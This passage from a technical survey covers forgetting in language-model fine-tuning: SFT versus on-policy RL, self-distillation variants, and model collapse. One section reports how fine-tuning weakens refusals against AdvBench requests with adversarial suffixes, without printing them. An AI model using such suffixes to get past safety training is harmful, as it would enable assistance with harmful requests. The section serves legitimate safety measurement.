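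The advantage of reverse KL depends on the settings. The forward-KL run used a learning rate of 0.15. At 0.01, the rate used for reverse KL, forward KL failed to learn the new peak. When Chen and colleagues moved the new peak further from the model's starting point, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting as well. On-policy training may therefore protect a model less when the new task requires responses unlike any it already produces.

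The simulation also leaves out prompts. Its reverse-KL samples include the old peak, so the model keeps training on what it had already learned. A language model training on Countdown, however, generates answers only to Countdown problems, not to chat questions. Training on those answers can preserve its other ways of answering Countdown problems, but the simulation doesn't explain why it should also preserve the model's chat ability.

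Shenfeld and colleagues give a more general argument for why on-policy training stays close to the original model. With a reward of 1 or 0, each update has two steps. The first removes the wrong answers, which gives the distribution closest to the current model of all those that are always right. The second moves the model towards that distribution. They prove that repeating these steps leads to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest KL divergence from the original, provided that the set of possible models has a certain regular geometry and can solve the task. Neural networks generally don't have this geometry, so the theorem describes a tendency in language models but doesn't guarantee it.

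### Learning from wrong answers

Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but gave a different reason. Shenfeld and colleagues describe that reason as learning from wrong answers, while Chen and colleagues describe it as the advantage estimator, the formula that turns rewards into weights for the update. These may be related, because GRPO's advantage estimator gives wrong answers a negative weight. If two of five responses are correct, the standard formula subtracts the average reward of 0.4 from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of 0.49. Each correct response then has a weight of 1.22 and each wrong one a weight of −0.82, so training makes the wrong ones less likely.

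Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on chemistry questions by separating the two differences between RL and SFT:

| | Samples from the current model | Samples from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Learns only from correct answers | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | SFT |

The methods that trained on the model's own samples forgot little for a given accuracy and stayed close to the original model. SimPO, which trains a model to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one, behaved like SFT. The source of the samples therefore explained the result, rather than the use of wrong answers.

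The REINFORCE results of Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion less clearly. Training with REINFORCE on MMLU or Countdown caused no measurable forgetting, but on Countdown it raised Llama's accuracy by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, so it had less chance to cause forgetting. On IFEval, the two methods improved Llama about equally, but performance on other tasks fell by 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. For Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE improved IFEval performance by a third as much as GRPO and still caused more forgetting. GRPO's advantage estimator, or the negative weights it produces, may therefore further reduce forgetting somewhat on IFEval, even if on-policy data accounts for most of the difference from SFT.

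### Forgetting in widely used models

Experiments that train a model on one narrow task may overstate how much models forget in practice, where developers train on broader data. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after training in almost 30 cases, mostly using models that other developers had released. It uses 12 public benchmarks and counts the questions on which each model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

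An average score can hide these changes. If 15 percent of answers go from right to wrong and 5 percent go the other way, accuracy falls by only 10 points. Some changes are also due to luck, because a model that doesn't know an answer sometimes guesses it. For questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share that goes from right to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

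where $a$ is accuracy. With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, this is 2 percent of questions. Subtracting it leaves 13 percent as forgetting in the example.

Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in most cases, mainly on questions about culture and factual knowledge. Training on reasoning caused about as much forgetting as general instruction tuning and improved mathematics and logic more. They grouped SFT and RL together for reasoning training because the two behaved similarly. This similarity appears to contradict the controlled experiments, but the released models also differ in their data, size and starting point, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

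Such comparisons can be misleading, as some individual models show. Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct, trained with GRPO, forgot a substantial amount in many subjects. Harmon and colleagues traced this mainly to the model following prompts poorly, which included producing random text in several languages. Intellect-2, also trained with reinforcement learning, forgot very little, but it had barely improved at the mathematics it was meant to learn. Models trained with SFT on a large collection of programming solutions forgot much more than models trained on a wider mix of subjects. Some of these programming models answered multiple-choice questions with a number when the test required a letter, so part of their measured forgetting was again due to wrong formatting rather than lost knowledge.

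However, format cannot explain all the differences between SFT and RL. Shenfeld and colleagues compared a model trained with RL and one trained with SFT that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. They gave both models random Wikipedia paragraphs, with no questions to answer, and measured how much training had changed which paragraphs each model represented internally as similar. On this measure, where 1 means no change from the original model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56.

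Forgetting can also affect some abilities and leave others intact. When Wu and colleagues trained Gemma on human MBPP answers, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by two thirds, but it still refused about 98 percent of harmful requests. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) therefore used 28 benchmarks to measure knowledge and reasoning, default behaviour such as verbosity and refusals, and reliability in following instructions. They trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data mixed with general data. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained on legal data changed by less than 1 percent on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 percent. Larger models did not consistently forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues also found the same trade-off under SFT in Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14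 billion parameters.

Thede and colleagues found the most forgetting after SFT on instructions and answers. DPO caused less, and when it followed SFT, it restored some of the lost abilities. Their DPO runs used a fixed preference dataset, so the responses were not strictly on-policy. They did not test reinforcement learning or vary who wrote the answers. Penalties that kept the models closer to their starting point reduced forgetting, but they also reduced what the models gained from training.

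## Self-distillation, in which a model is its own teacher

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, sampling new answers throughout training protected models from forgetting, but the training also required an automatic check to tell right answers from wrong ones. For many tasks, a developer has only a collection of worked answers. Self-distillation uses such answers, or some other source of information, to have a model produce its own training targets. The same model is both the teacher that supplies the targets and the student that trains on them.

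The teacher and student must differ in some way for the model to learn, and what it can learn depends on the difference the method adds. If they are the same model with the same prompt, training on unfiltered samples at temperature 1 gives a gradient that is zero on average. If the teacher supplies its whole next-token distribution instead of a sample, the gradient for token $j$ is $p_j - t_j$, the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is exactly zero for every token at every position.

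| Method | Author of the training text | What makes the targets differ from the student's own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and filtering | The model | A check that removes wrong answers |
| Context distillation | The model, with extra text in its prompt | The extra text, which the student's prompt omits |
| Rephrasing self-distillation | The model, with a reference answer in its prompt | The reference answer |
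| Generalised knowledge distillation | The student | The token probabilities of another model |
| Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation | The student | A worked example in the teacher's prompt |
| Gold-conditioned distillation | The author of the reference answers | The reference answer, as text and in the teacher's prompt |
| Simple self-distillation | The model | The temperature and truncation used in sampling |

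### Filters and hidden prompts

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an early filtering method. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, a script keeps the responses that end in the right answer, and the model trains on those. For a question the model got wrong, STaR puts the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on that reasoning with the hint removed from the prompt. Like STaR, later methods repeat sampling, filtering and training for several rounds.

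Unlike a filter, the hint can produce training data for questions that the model never answers correctly. Using a hint is also a simple case of context distillation, which Snell, Klein and Zhong described in 2022. The teacher has instructions or examples in its prompt, and the student learns to respond the same way without them. For example, if a model answers questions under the instruction "Reply in French" and then trains on those answers with the instruction removed, it learns to reply in French by default.

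Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, point out that earlier context distillation typically used one fixed context for every question, and that the student trained on text the teacher had written in advance. Later methods changed both features.

### Rephrasing the reference answers

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave the model a different reference answer for each question. Their hypothesis was that forgetting comes from the gap between a dataset's answers and the model's own distribution. Rephrasing self-distillation has three steps:

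1. The model receives the question $x$ and the reference answer $y$, with an instruction to use the reference as a guide and write its own response $\tilde{y}$.
2. Where the task allows it, a script compares the final answer in $\tilde{y}$ with the one in $y$. If they differ, the original answer stays in the dataset.
3. The model trains on the resulting answers with the ordinary SFT loss, $-\ln p(\tilde{y} \mid x)$, in which the prompt no longer contains the reference.

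Using the original answer when a rewrite fails keeps every question in the data, whereas Ren and colleagues dropped those questions. But the questions that are hardest for the model are then likely to keep their original answers, whose wording is less familiar to it.

Most of the experiments used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat. The table shows accuracy on function calling (OpenFunctions), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

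| Training data | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| OpenFunctions, original answers | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| OpenFunctions, rephrased | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K, original answers | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K, rephrased | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder (programming), original answers | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| MagiCoder, rephrased | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

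Rephrasing made little difference on the trained task. The OpenFunctions scores are consistent with a test of 112 requests, so rephrasing's lead of 1.8 points would be two requests. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the deficit after training on rephrased MagiCoder answers is one problem. Rephrasing had a clearer effect on other tasks. Training on the original function calls lowered GSM8K accuracy by 8 points, while training on rephrased ones hardly changed it. But rephrasing did not always prevent such losses, since the model's accuracy on function calls fell by more than half after it trained on the rephrased MagiCoder answers.

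Wu and colleagues later found that, in two of four cases, training on rephrased answers led to lower accuracy on the trained task than training on the original answers. So the 2024 results support rephrasing mainly as a way to limit forgetting.

### Safety after rephrasing

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals. Yang and colleagues tested this with harmful requests from AdvBench, both alone and with an adversarial suffix, which is text designed to defeat the model's safety training. They measured general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared the model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Each cell shows the result after training on the original answers, followed by the result after training on rephrased ones.

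| Training data | Safe responses (%) | Safe responses with suffix (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 99.8 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| OpenFunctions | 98.3 / 99.2 | 87.3 / 94.4 | 35.5 / 67.7 |
| GSM8K | 82.1 / 87.1 | 54.8 / 65.6 | 23.4 / 66.7 |
| MagiCoder | 96.7 / 97.9 | 83.7 / 88.7 | 76.5 / 76.1 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 86.5 / 96.2 | 52.7 / 86.2 | 27.6 / 65.1 |
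| LIMA (general instructions) | 81.4 / 94.4 | 58.1 / 78.1 | 41.3 / 59.4 |
| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 91.5 / 96.0 | 61.5 / 87.5 | 65.3 / 72.9 |

Rephrasing improved safety on every dataset, but after training on rephrased GSM8K solutions the model still gave unsafe responses to 13 percent of the plain requests, up from 0.2 percent before training. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 66.0 percent to 23.4 percent after training on the original solutions, but was 66.7 percent after training on the rephrased ones. Part of the drop may reflect style, because a model that has learned to write terse solutions to school problems may also give terse answers in conversation.

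The safety score is based on matching keywords in the response, so it detects standard refusals but doesn't measure whether a response would help someone do harm. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one collection of harmful requests and fixed suffixes, which leaves other kinds of attack untested.

Two further experiments tested whether the effect depends on the setup. The first trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, rather than just a small LoRA addition. Accuracy on function calls fell from 19.6 to 5.4 percent with the original answers and to 16.1 percent with rephrased ones. The second trained a stronger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on function calling. It forgot less with rephrased answers but still lost 2 points on GSM8K and 4 on HumanEval. General-knowledge scores barely changed with either kind of answer.

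### Feedback on the student's own text

A model writes its rephrased answers once, before training, so they stop being on-policy after the first update. SFT on these answers also trains the model to predict each token after a correct prefix from the dataset, but in use the model continues from its own earlier tokens. One mistake can therefore produce a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

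Agarwal and colleagues addressed this mismatch in 2024 with generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), a form of on-policy distillation. The teacher is usually a larger model, and its greater ability is the source of the new information. GKD becomes self-distillation if the teacher is the same model as the student but has additional information in its prompt. Three groups independently proposed this approach in early 2026.

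### A worked example in the teacher's prompt

One of them was the group of Shenfeld and colleagues, whose demonstration-conditioned self-distillation needs a dataset of questions $x$, each with a worked example $c$ of a good answer. A training step proceeds as follows:

1. The student receives only the question and writes a response.
2. The teacher's prompt contains the question, the worked example and a request for a response of its own. The teacher doesn't write anything. It only computes its next-token probabilities at each position of the student's response.
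3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way, typically 1 to 5 percent, towards the student's new weights.

The stated loss is the reverse KL divergence

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\bigr)$$

although Shenfeld and colleagues report that forward KL worked best in practice. Suppose the student gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the worked example changes the teacher's probabilities to 20, 75 and 5 percent. The forward-KL gradient is then (0.70, −0.66, −0.04), so the update makes the second token more likely at the expense of the first. Without the worked example, all three entries would be zero.

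The method can also be read as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward for each token:

$$r_t = \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the example, the second token scores 2.12 and the first scores -1.50. These scores replace the scoring rule that reinforcement learning normally requires, but the method only works if the model behaves well with the worked example in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on a tool-use dataset. The model solved 42 percent of the tasks without the examples and all of them with the examples. A perfect score is unsurprising when the prompt contains the solution, so the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and judged the reasoning valid in every one. The teacher's distribution diverged from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the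 same examples.

The results table gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on six general benchmarks. The methods compared include dynamic fine-tuning, which gives unlikely tokens less weight, and SFT followed by a repair stage that distils the original model on general prompts.

| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
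| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT and repair stage | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with demonstration-conditioned self-distillation learned the most on all three tasks and lost at most one point on the general benchmarks. In a further experiment, one model trained on the three tasks in turn. It kept its earlier skills while acquiring new ones under demonstration-conditioned self-distillation, whereas under SFT each skill declined soon after training moved to the next task.

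Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well a model learns new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. SFT on questions and answers about the articles reached 80 percent accuracy, and demonstration-conditioned self-distillation reached 89 percent. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT scored 80 percent and self-distillation scored 98 percent. The teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer. When it contained only the article, accuracy fell from 89 to 75 percent, and it was lower still with only the answer.

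Part of the benefit comes from training on text the student wrote. On tool use, the researchers also trained the student on responses the teacher had written in advance, with either the teacher's sampled tokens or its full probabilities as targets. Both versions did better than ordinary SFT but worse than training on the student's current responses. Piskorz and colleagues found no such advantage when the teacher was a larger model, so the result may depend on the kind of teacher.

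The method needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and takes four times as long. It also depends on how well a model can use an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Students sometimes start their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" because the teacher's prompt contained a text, even though their own prompts don't. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this.

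### Tests on other models and on recent news

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, obtained much worse results with demonstration-conditioned self-distillation. They compared it with SFT and with a method of their own, gold-conditioned distillation, in which the student doesn't write anything. Both roles read through the fixed reference answer $y^*$ token by token, and the teacher's prompt also contains that whole answer. The loss over its $N$ tokens is

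$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y^*_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\bigr)$$

The teacher usually gives the reference token a high probability but leaves some for alternatives, such as "mass" where the reference has "weight", whereas SFT treats the reference token as the only acceptable one. Zhu and colleagues analyzed reference tokens about which the teacher was relatively uncertain. The original model gave these tokens an average probability of 10 percent, and the teacher gave them 55 percent. After training, the average was 94 percent with SFT and 86 percent with gold-conditioned distillation.

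Each cell of the next table gives accuracy on tool use, followed by accuracy on questions about news from after the models' training data ends. For the news test, the models trained on 400 paraphrased questions and answers and then answered the original questions, so memorising the wording was not enough.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation | Gold-conditioned distillation |
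|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 34.0 / 1.5 | 60.8 / 36.8 | 55.7 / 10.3 | 66.3 / 38.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 36.1 / 1.0 | 62.9 / 35.5 | 60.8 / 7.8 | 71.1 / 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 52.6 / 0.3 | 66.0 / 48.3 | 35.1 / 5.8 | 67.0 / 45.8 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 55.7 / not tested | 62.9 / not tested | 63.9 / not tested | 65.0 / not tested |

Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation lowered Llama 3.1 8B's tool-use accuracy by 17.5 points. An unlucky run can't explain the drop, because accuracy over five runs averaged 35.6 percent with a standard deviation of 0.7. The model's accuracy on biology questions also fell, from 70.8 to 43.9 percent. Gold-conditioned distillation beat SFT by far less, averaging 66.9 percent on tool use over five runs against 66.0 for SFT. The tool-use test has only 97 requests, so the difference between 66.0 and 67.0 percent is one request.

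Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure on news to the student's responses. When the student has no information about an event, it generates a wrong answer, and the teacher has to give feedback on text that was wrong from the start. Training on a fixed reference answer gives the student the correct fact in every pass. Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation preserved general abilities best in the news test, but the model also learned so little that it had little opportunity to lose them.

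Zhu and colleagues proposed the method that won their comparison, which is a reason for caution. They tried to make the comparison fair by running the competing method's released code, switching its loss to forward KL, and trying five or six learning rates on the news data, none of which helped much. Other differences could still explain part of the conflict with the original results.

- Shenfeld and colleagues mostly trained for two passes on skills and reported the checkpoint with the best validation score. Zhu and colleagues trained for four passes and reported the last checkpoint, which penalises a method that peaks early.
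- In the disaster test, the teacher's prompt held an entire article as well as the answer. In the news test, it held only a short answer, and Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that an answer alone was much less effective.
- The weak results with the 3-billion-parameter model agree with the original paper. The collapse of the Llama model doesn't, since it is larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the original experiments.

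Gold-conditioned distillation trains on the same text as SFT and changes only the target probabilities, yet it did better than SFT on tool use for all four models. Label smoothing, a standard technique that spreads some probability evenly over all other tokens, helped by at most about 3 points and sometimes hurt. The model's own probabilities for alternative tokens therefore seem to matter, even when someone else wrote the text.

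### Losses in mathematical reasoning

Two other groups found that closely related methods can leave a model less accurate at mathematics than it was before training. Both studied models that write long reasoning before they answer.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, first examined how including a solution in the prompt changes a model's responses. On problems that were hard for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, its responses without the solution averaged 13,054 tokens and contained about 180 words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the full solution in the prompt, its responses averaged 1,873 tokens and contained fewer than 9 such words.

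The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 responses of each kind, all with correct final answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 54.8 percent to 51.0 percent after training on the ordinary responses, and to 20.2 percent after training on the responses written with the solution in view. On the easier MATH500 test, it fell from 92.2 percent to 90.9 and 65.5 percent, respectively. The model had written every response itself, so training on a model's own correct responses can still make it much less accurate.

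The two sets also differ greatly in length, so the result doesn't show by itself that the missing expressions of doubt caused the damage. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports that four models all lost accuracy on AIME after training on 800 of their own reasoning traces without such expressions. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 50 to 30 percent. In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues penalised ten words of doubt during GRPO training. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. Suppressing doubt therefore appears to explain some of the loss but perhaps not all of it.

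Training on the student's current responses didn't solve the problem. The DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy fell by about 40 percent of its starting value when the teacher had the full solution in its prompt, while GRPO raised it from 54.7 to 56.0. Accuracy fell less when the teacher saw only the solution's final write-up, without the reasoning.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, separated the effect of the teacher's identity from the effect of the information in its prompt. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 37.2 percent on three sets of competition problems before training and 39.2 percent after distillation from Qwen3 8B on the student's own responses. When the 8B teacher also had the solution in its prompt, the student's average fell to 35.0 percent, below its starting score. It fell further, to 30.8 percent, when the teacher was the student's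 own initial version with the solution in its prompt. Four other reasoning models also lost accuracy under self-distillation, by 0.8 to 5.7 points.

These losses appeared mainly when the models could write very long responses. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better. With 32,000 or more, the original models improved further and the trained ones gained less. Kaur and colleagues trace this to what they call forks, positions at which no next token has a probability above 25 percent and several lines of reasoning remain open. With the full solution in the prompt, the median share of positions that were forks in a Qwen3 4B response fell from 8.3 to 3.5 percent. A teacher that can read the solution has little need to explore alternatives, so training on its probabilities discourages the student from exploring, which the student still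 needs to do when it faces a new problem without the solution.

Self-distillation can still help a reasoning model. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train Olmo 3 7B Think on medical questions, with examples that contained no detailed reasoning. Accuracy rose from 31.2 to 43.7 percent and responses became only 9 percent shorter, whereas SFT reduced accuracy to 23.5 percent. This fits the finding that self-distillation does less harm when the teacher's prompt contains less information.

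The variety of the problems may also matter. In earlier work, a similar method improved chemistry scores, but the questions were of only six types, all of which appeared in both training and testing. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly produced high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. Short, confident answers seem to work only on familiar kinds of problem.

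### Self-distillation for code without a correctness filter

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one response to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest with ordinary SFT. They used no reference solutions, no separate teacher and no test of whether the programs worked. Qwen3 30B Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent. The share of problems it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5 to 71.6 percent. Five other models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

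The difference between teacher and student comes from the sampling settings. Besides changing the temperature $T$, the program truncated the distribution, which means that at each position it sampled only from a set $S$ of the most likely tokens. The training target for a token in $S$ is

$$t_j = \frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_{k \in S} p_k^{1/T}}$$

and the target for every other token is zero. Suppose that only one number is correct at some point in a program, that the model gives it a probability of 80 percent, and that the next nine tokens share 5 percent. Sampling from the ten most likely tokens at temperature 1 raises the correct number to 80/85, or 94 percent. Now suppose that ten reasonable ways to begin a function have 9.5 percent each. Truncation raises each of them to 10 percent and leaves the choice among them as open as before.

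Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why the method works. Code mixes positions that require precision with positions where variety is useful, and a single temperature can't suit both. Training on truncated samples teaches the model to drop unlikely tokens, so a higher temperature at test time can add variety with less risk of errors. Qwen3 30B Instruct scored 55.3 percent after self-distillation, while changing only the original model's temperature produced scores between 41.3 and 43.5 percent.

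The explanation leaves open where the extra accuracy comes from. A student that matched its targets perfectly would, at temperature 1, behave exactly like the original model under the training settings. The gain must therefore come from applying a second temperature and truncation at test time, from the way the network generalises what it learned, or from both. Either way, the training helped the model make better use of what it could already do, without adding information about which programs were correct.

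These results are consistent with the decline Thinking Machines saw when training Qwen3 32B on its own unfiltered answers, because those answers were sampled at temperature 1.

### Model collapse

Repeating unfiltered self-training many times is riskier than doing it once because it can lead to model collapse, the progressive loss of variety and accuracy when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before.

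Sampling alone can cause it. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 1 percent of its responses and writes 100 responses, and a new model learns exactly the frequencies in those 100. The probability that the phrase appears in none of them is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. In that case the new model never uses it, and no later generation can recover it. More generally, let $D$ be the probability that two responses from the same model differ. If each generation learns the exact frequencies in $n$ responses from the previous one, the average value of $D$ after $k$ generations is

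$$D_k = D_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

With 100 responses per generation, $D$ falls by 1 percent after one generation, 63 percent after 100 and more than 99.99 percent after 1,000. The average probability of each response stays the same, which matches the zero average gradient. Chance alone determines which responses disappear. Real models generalise between similar phrases and don't copy frequencies exactly, so the formula illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict its speed.

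A correctness filter adds useful information that can outweigh this loss, but mostly in the first round. The divergence that the filter creates shrinks as the model improves, from 1.39 nats when the model is right 25 percent of the time to 0.11 nats at 90 percent and zero at 100 percent, where the filter removes nothing. The loss of variety from finite sampling continues in every round. A filter that checks only final answers also keeps faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and later rounds can reinforce it. Some methods limit the damage by restarting each round from the original weights, as STaR does, or by mixing in some of the original data.

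A teacher that follows the student too closely creates a similar loop within a single training run. The student becomes more confident, the teacher copies its weights, and the teacher's next targets are more confident still. When Zhu and colleagues copied the student into the teacher after every step of gold-conditioned distillation, Qwen2.5 3B scored zero on tool use, compared with 66.3 percent when the teacher moved 1 percent of the way toward the student's weights at each step. Shenfeld and colleagues also found training unstable when the teacher had the same weights as the student. Kim and colleagues got their best results in mathematics with a fixed teacher, but in the other two studies fixing the teacher reduced what the model learned.

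Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* that most research on collapse concerns many successive generations or the replacement of real data. They instead studied one short round. They had small base models write about 5 million tokens of text without a prompt, then trained each model on its own text for 40 passes at a very low learning rate. Qwen2.5 0.5B improved on several tests of reasoning and code. On GSM8K, text sampled at a temperature of 1.25 produced a sharp early gain that then faded towards the starting level. Llama 3.2 1B gained nothing in mathematics and got considerably worse at programming. The training text stayed fixed during these runs, so the fading gain was not collapse across generations. Whether a round of unfiltered text helps therefore depends on the model, and any benefit can fade with further training.

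## Likelihood, authorship or shared training history

Alemohammad and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on text from other models, so we can ask whether a model's own text has any effect beyond that of being predictable.

Training on a given sentence has the same effect whether a person or a model wrote it. The author can matter only through the choice of words, so the practical question is whether knowing the author helps predict a text's effect once its perplexity is known.

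### What each account predicts

On the likelihood account, perplexity explains the whole benefit, so human answers should train a model as well as its own answers do if they are equally correct and have equal perplexity. On the authorship account, the model's own answers should still train it better. The lineage account extends this advantage to text from other models that share its initial weights or training history.

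Several results favour likelihood as the explanation. Masking the unlikely tokens in human answers protected the model's other abilities about as well as replacing the answers with the model's own. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports that, across many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to improve it more. Perplexity predicted the gain better than text length or topical similarity to the test did.

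Most such evidence can't distinguish between the three accounts, because related models also assign high probability to each other's text. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) compares summaries by legal experts, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 14B as training text for four smaller Qwen3 models. The smaller models learned best from Qwen3 14B's summaries, which also had the lowest perplexity under them, a result consistent with all three accounts.

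### Text from four sources

Alemohammad and colleagues trained one student, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on text from four models: the student itself, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each model generated about 5 million tokens at a temperature of 1.25, prompted only with the start-of-text marker. The researchers removed samples that overlapped with the test questions and repeated the training on three separate subsets of each model's text.

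The student's own text helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5 7B, then Qwen3 8B, then Llama. This order was clearest in reasoning, mathematics and code, and less clear on multiple-choice comprehension tests. Llama's text often made the student worse. Qwen3 8B is stronger than Qwen2.5 7B, but its developers trained it differently, so Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that shared training history matters more than the author's ability. Models of different sizes can't have the same initial weights, so any advantage of Qwen2.5 7B must come from similar data and training methods.

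A reverse experiment tested whether Qwen's text is simply better. Llama 3.2 1B did no better after training on text from Qwen2.5 0.5B than after training on its own, and it did worse on two comprehension tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. In mathematics and programming, however, neither text gave Llama meaningful gains, so the experiment provides little evidence about the subjects in which Qwen had gained most from its own text.

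Resemblance to the test questions didn't explain the gains either. The researchers split Qwen's own text by its similarity to GSM8K problems and trained separate models on the two parts. Accuracy on GSM8K followed almost the same curve for both, even though one part had no measurable connection to school mathematics. This suggests a general change in the model's behaviour, perhaps in how it sets out or ends an answer.

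In a separate experiment with Pythia models, whose original training data is public, the researchers tested whether self-training works by rehearsing memorised passages. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of documents from that data and counted how often it reproduced the continuation exactly. After Pythia 6.9B trained on its own text at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the number of ordinary prose passages it reproduced fell from about 540 to 34, while its ARC-Challenge accuracy rose by about 2.5 points. Rehearsing memorised text would have raised both figures.

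### The match at nine nats per token

The most direct evidence against the likelihood account is that two of the four texts were almost equally likely but had different effects. Under Qwen2.5 0.5B, the mean negative log-likelihood was 9.10 nats per token for its own text and 9.01 for Llama's. Fine-tuning on its own text improved Qwen's reasoning, while the slightly more likely Llama text left it unchanged or worse. Under Llama, the averages were also close, at 8.88 for its own text and 8.93 for Qwen's, and the effects again differed.

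These averages are very high. A loss of 9.10 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 9,000, whereas Wu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.83 for human programming answers under Llama 3 8B. Guessing uniformly among about 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's vocabulary, would give a loss of 11.9 nats. Much of the matched text may therefore be close to incoherent, which is plausible because it was sampled at a temperature of 1.25 without excluding unlikely tokens.

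Incoherent text is improbable under any model, whatever its source, so two corpora that consist mostly of such text can have similar averages even if their readable parts differ. Suppose a fifth of the student's own text is coherent and averages 2 nats per token, while the rest averages 10.9, which gives an overall mean of 9.1. If a fifth of Llama's text is coherent and averages 3.5 nats, while the rest averages 10.4, the overall mean is 9.0. The perplexity of the coherent parts would then differ by a factor of 4.5, even though the overall means are nearly equal.

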